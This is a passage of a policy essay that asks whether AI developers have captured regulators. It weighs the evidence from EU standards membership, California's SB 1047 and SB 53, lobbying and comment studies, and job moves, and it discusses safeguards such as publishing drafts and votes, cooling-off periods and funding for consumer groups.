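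Companies have a more formal role on the European standards committee for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. This is a serious imbalance, given the legal weight of European harmonised standards. But membership figures don't show what companies changed. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and a consultancy that sells compliance services may want stricter rules than a developer does. The committee has also worked mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, rather than on reports about frontier models.

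### California's two bills

The history of SB 1047 and SB 53 is the best American example of a shift in policy. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, including one to stop the attorney general from suing a company over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made some of the changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill.

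An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. In August, OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows a similar substitution only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the state's.

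The law moved towards what most companies had openly asked for. That meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test, but not all of it. Start-ups, investors, some academics and several members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, so companies were not the only possible cause of the veto. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A critic would also have to show that SB 1047 would have served the public better, which is plausible but can't be tested now.

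Even if companies did weaken California's law, the result would probably be weak capture. Before SB 53, California did not specifically require frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report critical incidents, and now it requires both. The missing audit requirement is a reason to strengthen the law rather than repeal it.

### What officials hear

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of complex technical material to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for the length of the comments, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited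 significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

This counts against one version of the charge, but the study measured citations and other references to sources, and a company's most valuable evidence may be an engineering detail that it can state without citing anyone. The researchers also left out reports that commenters had attached, because they wanted to study the evidence in the comments themselves.

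Companies can also talk to officials in private. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. It also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered that year. An official who hears from companies three times as often as from everyone else will know the companies' objections much better than anyone else's, though that doesn't mean the official will concede to them.

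Research on other American rules is mixed on whether comments influence them. Tran and colleagues describe studies in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence than others on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a powerful group's comment and then rejected it, apparently to protect the rule against a lawsuit.

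### People who change jobs

The author notes in the Carnegie study by Ziosi and others show how small the world of AI policy is. By the time the study came out on 10 November 2026, co-author Michael Chen had joined California's emergency office and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic. Cuéllar had helped lead the expert report that preceded SB 53 and had written a chapter on agencies' defences against industry influence for Carpenter and Moss's book. Two more co-authors were at Coefficient Giving, and one of its main donors was an early investor in Anthropic.

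Dean Ball, who advised on the study, had joined OpenAI. In his 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he doubts that technology companies lobby for rules to shut out competitors. He published it before he took the job, and readers can judge its argument on the evidence, but they should know about the move.

These moves are consistent with Kwak's account, because former colleagues are likely to trust one another. They don't show that anyone changed a recommendation to please a future employer. A developer may hire a policy expert for their knowledge, and a state office that hires one can ask companies better questions. Finding evidence of influence would require comparing people who later joined a company with similar people who did not, to see whether the first group had treated the company more gently.

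Companies have tried to influence the rules, sometimes in ways that would have weakened them, and some rules did become weaker. Critics have mostly failed to show that the companies' efforts caused the changes and that the changes harmed the public. They may never be able to show this for a voluntary body that publishes neither its drafts nor its votes.

### Too weak or too costly?

Some critics think AI companies want weak standards, and others think they want costly ones. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an October column in the Los Angeles Times, takes the first view, arguing that AI leaders welcome regulation only if they have designed it. It compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, who in 2022 asked Congress to put cryptocurrency under an underfunded regulator instead of a tougher one.

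The column also raises the concern that nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the federal standards institute, which houses the centre that OpenAI wants as the main American overseer. But academic institutions belong to the consortium too, and membership doesn't give a company control.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, takes the second view. According to the newsletter AI Central, he has called the companies' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors through compliance costs. AI Central agrees, and says the White House accord could shut out smaller companies if Congress turned it into law, because its signatories already have the safety teams and board oversight that smaller companies would have to build. The newsletter also complains that the accord has no deadlines or enforcement. Both complaints could be right, but a law with the same gaps might cost a small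 company very little.

Companies can benefit from costly rules without deceiving anyone. The economist Bruce Yandle compared some political alliances to those between Baptists, who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who profited from the bans. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical. A safety group might sincerely campaign for a thorough audit that happens to suit the largest developer.

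Suppose a required audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of Tarnfield's $10 billion revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a rival that earns $50 million. SB 53's $500 million threshold would exempt the rival from most safety duties. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, and it would already be spending far more than $5 million on training. One of Wei's interviewees said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

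A rule could also be a barrier if some developers can't comply with it, however much they spend. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own servers could fairly easily meet a duty to switch it off everywhere, but a developer that lets people download its model couldn't. Rules of this kind deserve more suspicion than a form that is expensive to complete.

An unequal burden also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's point that worthwhile safety rules can still favour large companies. Drug trials protect patients, for example, but a big manufacturer can pay for them more easily than a small one. Politics can also favour small companies. Under oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

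A company's position on specific proposals would help to show what it wants.

| Proposal | A company that wants weak standards | A company that wants to shut out rivals | A company that wants useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the best test result, at little cost | Opposes it | Gains little from it | Supports it |
| Pay for an expensive audit that reveals little | Opposes it, unless it prevents something stricter | Supports it | Asks for a better audit |
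| Exempt small developers of low-risk models | Doesn't mind | Opposes it | Supports it |
| Replace state laws with a less demanding federal one | Supports it | Gains little from it | Opposes it |

Private letters and draft amendments would be better evidence than speeches. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Outcomes after a rule takes effect would also be useful evidence. If fewer new developers appear in places with the rule than in similar places without it, and the reports reveal little, the rule works as a barrier to entry, whether or not that was intended.

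The evidence so far fits the charge of weakness better. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed effects on competition, and two of those doubted that companies were trying to build barriers. SB 1047 was a good opportunity for large developers to keep out rivals with costly rules, yet most of them fought it. OpenAI's 2026 request for wider incident reporting fits neither charge well. It may reflect a real change of mind, or a wish to look responsible after the Hugging Face breach.

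### Why companies should take part

Developers are the only ones who have run many of the tests that a disclosure standard covers, and they have most of the data. In a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that some new risks may be visible only to people who work close to frontier development, but also warns against letting companies become the only judges of what regulators know. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to large companies that have an interest in the answer.

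A committee without engineers can easily write a rule that nobody can follow. Suppose it required 1,000 attempts at Tarnfield's network test on each of 30 versions of the model saved during training. If an attempt costs $2,000 in computing, complying would cost $60 million. A Tarnfield engineer would notice this at once and might suggest 200 attempts on the finished model, which would cost $400,000. Readers would still learn how often the model succeeds with the best tools.

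The engineers' earlier objection had also led to a change, which replaced the best result with a box marked "result". Both objections were reasonable, but the second change removed the fact that readers needed. A committee can therefore ask whether any company's proposal gives readers the same information with less work or gives them less information. The committee doesn't have to guess at motives to apply this test.

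Yoo offers another reason for wide participation. One company may supply the data for an AI system, another may train the model, and a third may adapt it for customers. Standards have to specify who is responsible for what, and a developer writing them alone might assign the awkward duties to its customers. This argument supports including companies that buy and adapt models as much as it supports including developers.

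Keeping developers out wouldn't make a standard neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who might also try to steer a regulator.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

It is reasonable to require proof of capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, before accusing a company of it, but not before taking precautions, because a missing test result does the same harm whether or not anyone meant to hide it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter stress that capture varies between agencies and regulations, which is a reason to think good design can reduce it.

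The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Those campaigns have called for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Rules on contact would be useful for AI. Complete separation would be harder than it is for tobacco, because health officials can study cigarettes without the manufacturer's help, while an AI regulator can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access.

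The most relevant evidence on limiting industry seats comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. The health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined their members' votes and financial ties from 1997 to 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

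This supports limits on any one company's representatives. But the problem may be worse for disclosure standards, because drug companies want their rivals' products to fail, whereas all AI developers might prefer to keep their worst test results private. A limit on developers' combined votes would be safer, although nobody has tested one on an AI standard.

A standards body should publish its drafts, the comments it receives and its votes. Tran and colleagues could study who supplied evidence to regulators only because most American agencies publish the comments they receive, and they still had to file a freedom of information request for some comments. Publication doesn't stop companies from influencing a rule, as the research on business comments shows, but it lets outsiders see what each company asked for and whether it got it. The body should also publish its reason for each important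 change, because outsiders can't tell from the comments alone why it chose Tarnfield's wording.

The evidence for cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an overseer and a company, is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be lower quality. But a study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. It did find signs of favouritism among lawyers based in Washington.

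Neither study tested a waiting period. A waiting period would probably help most if it applied to people who make decisions about individual companies, such as an official who reviews Tarnfield's incident reports or a board member who votes on its test rules. A long ban on everyone who has ever worked on AI policy would mainly shrink a group of experts that is already too small.

Funding places for public-interest groups would help a consumer group that can afford to attend only three of 20 drafting meetings. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work, though they have no vote on the final standards. In California, consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a hearing on insurance prices can recover their costs from the insurer. Supporters say the system has saved drivers billions of dollars, but some of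 them have received the payments, so their estimate needs independent checking. Insurers say the system causes delays.

For AI, the consumer group's specialist would need both a travel budget and access to the test logs, under the same confidentiality rules as everyone else on the committee. Otherwise, when Tarnfield's engineers said that set-ups differed too much for a fair comparison, the specialist could not tell whether they were right.
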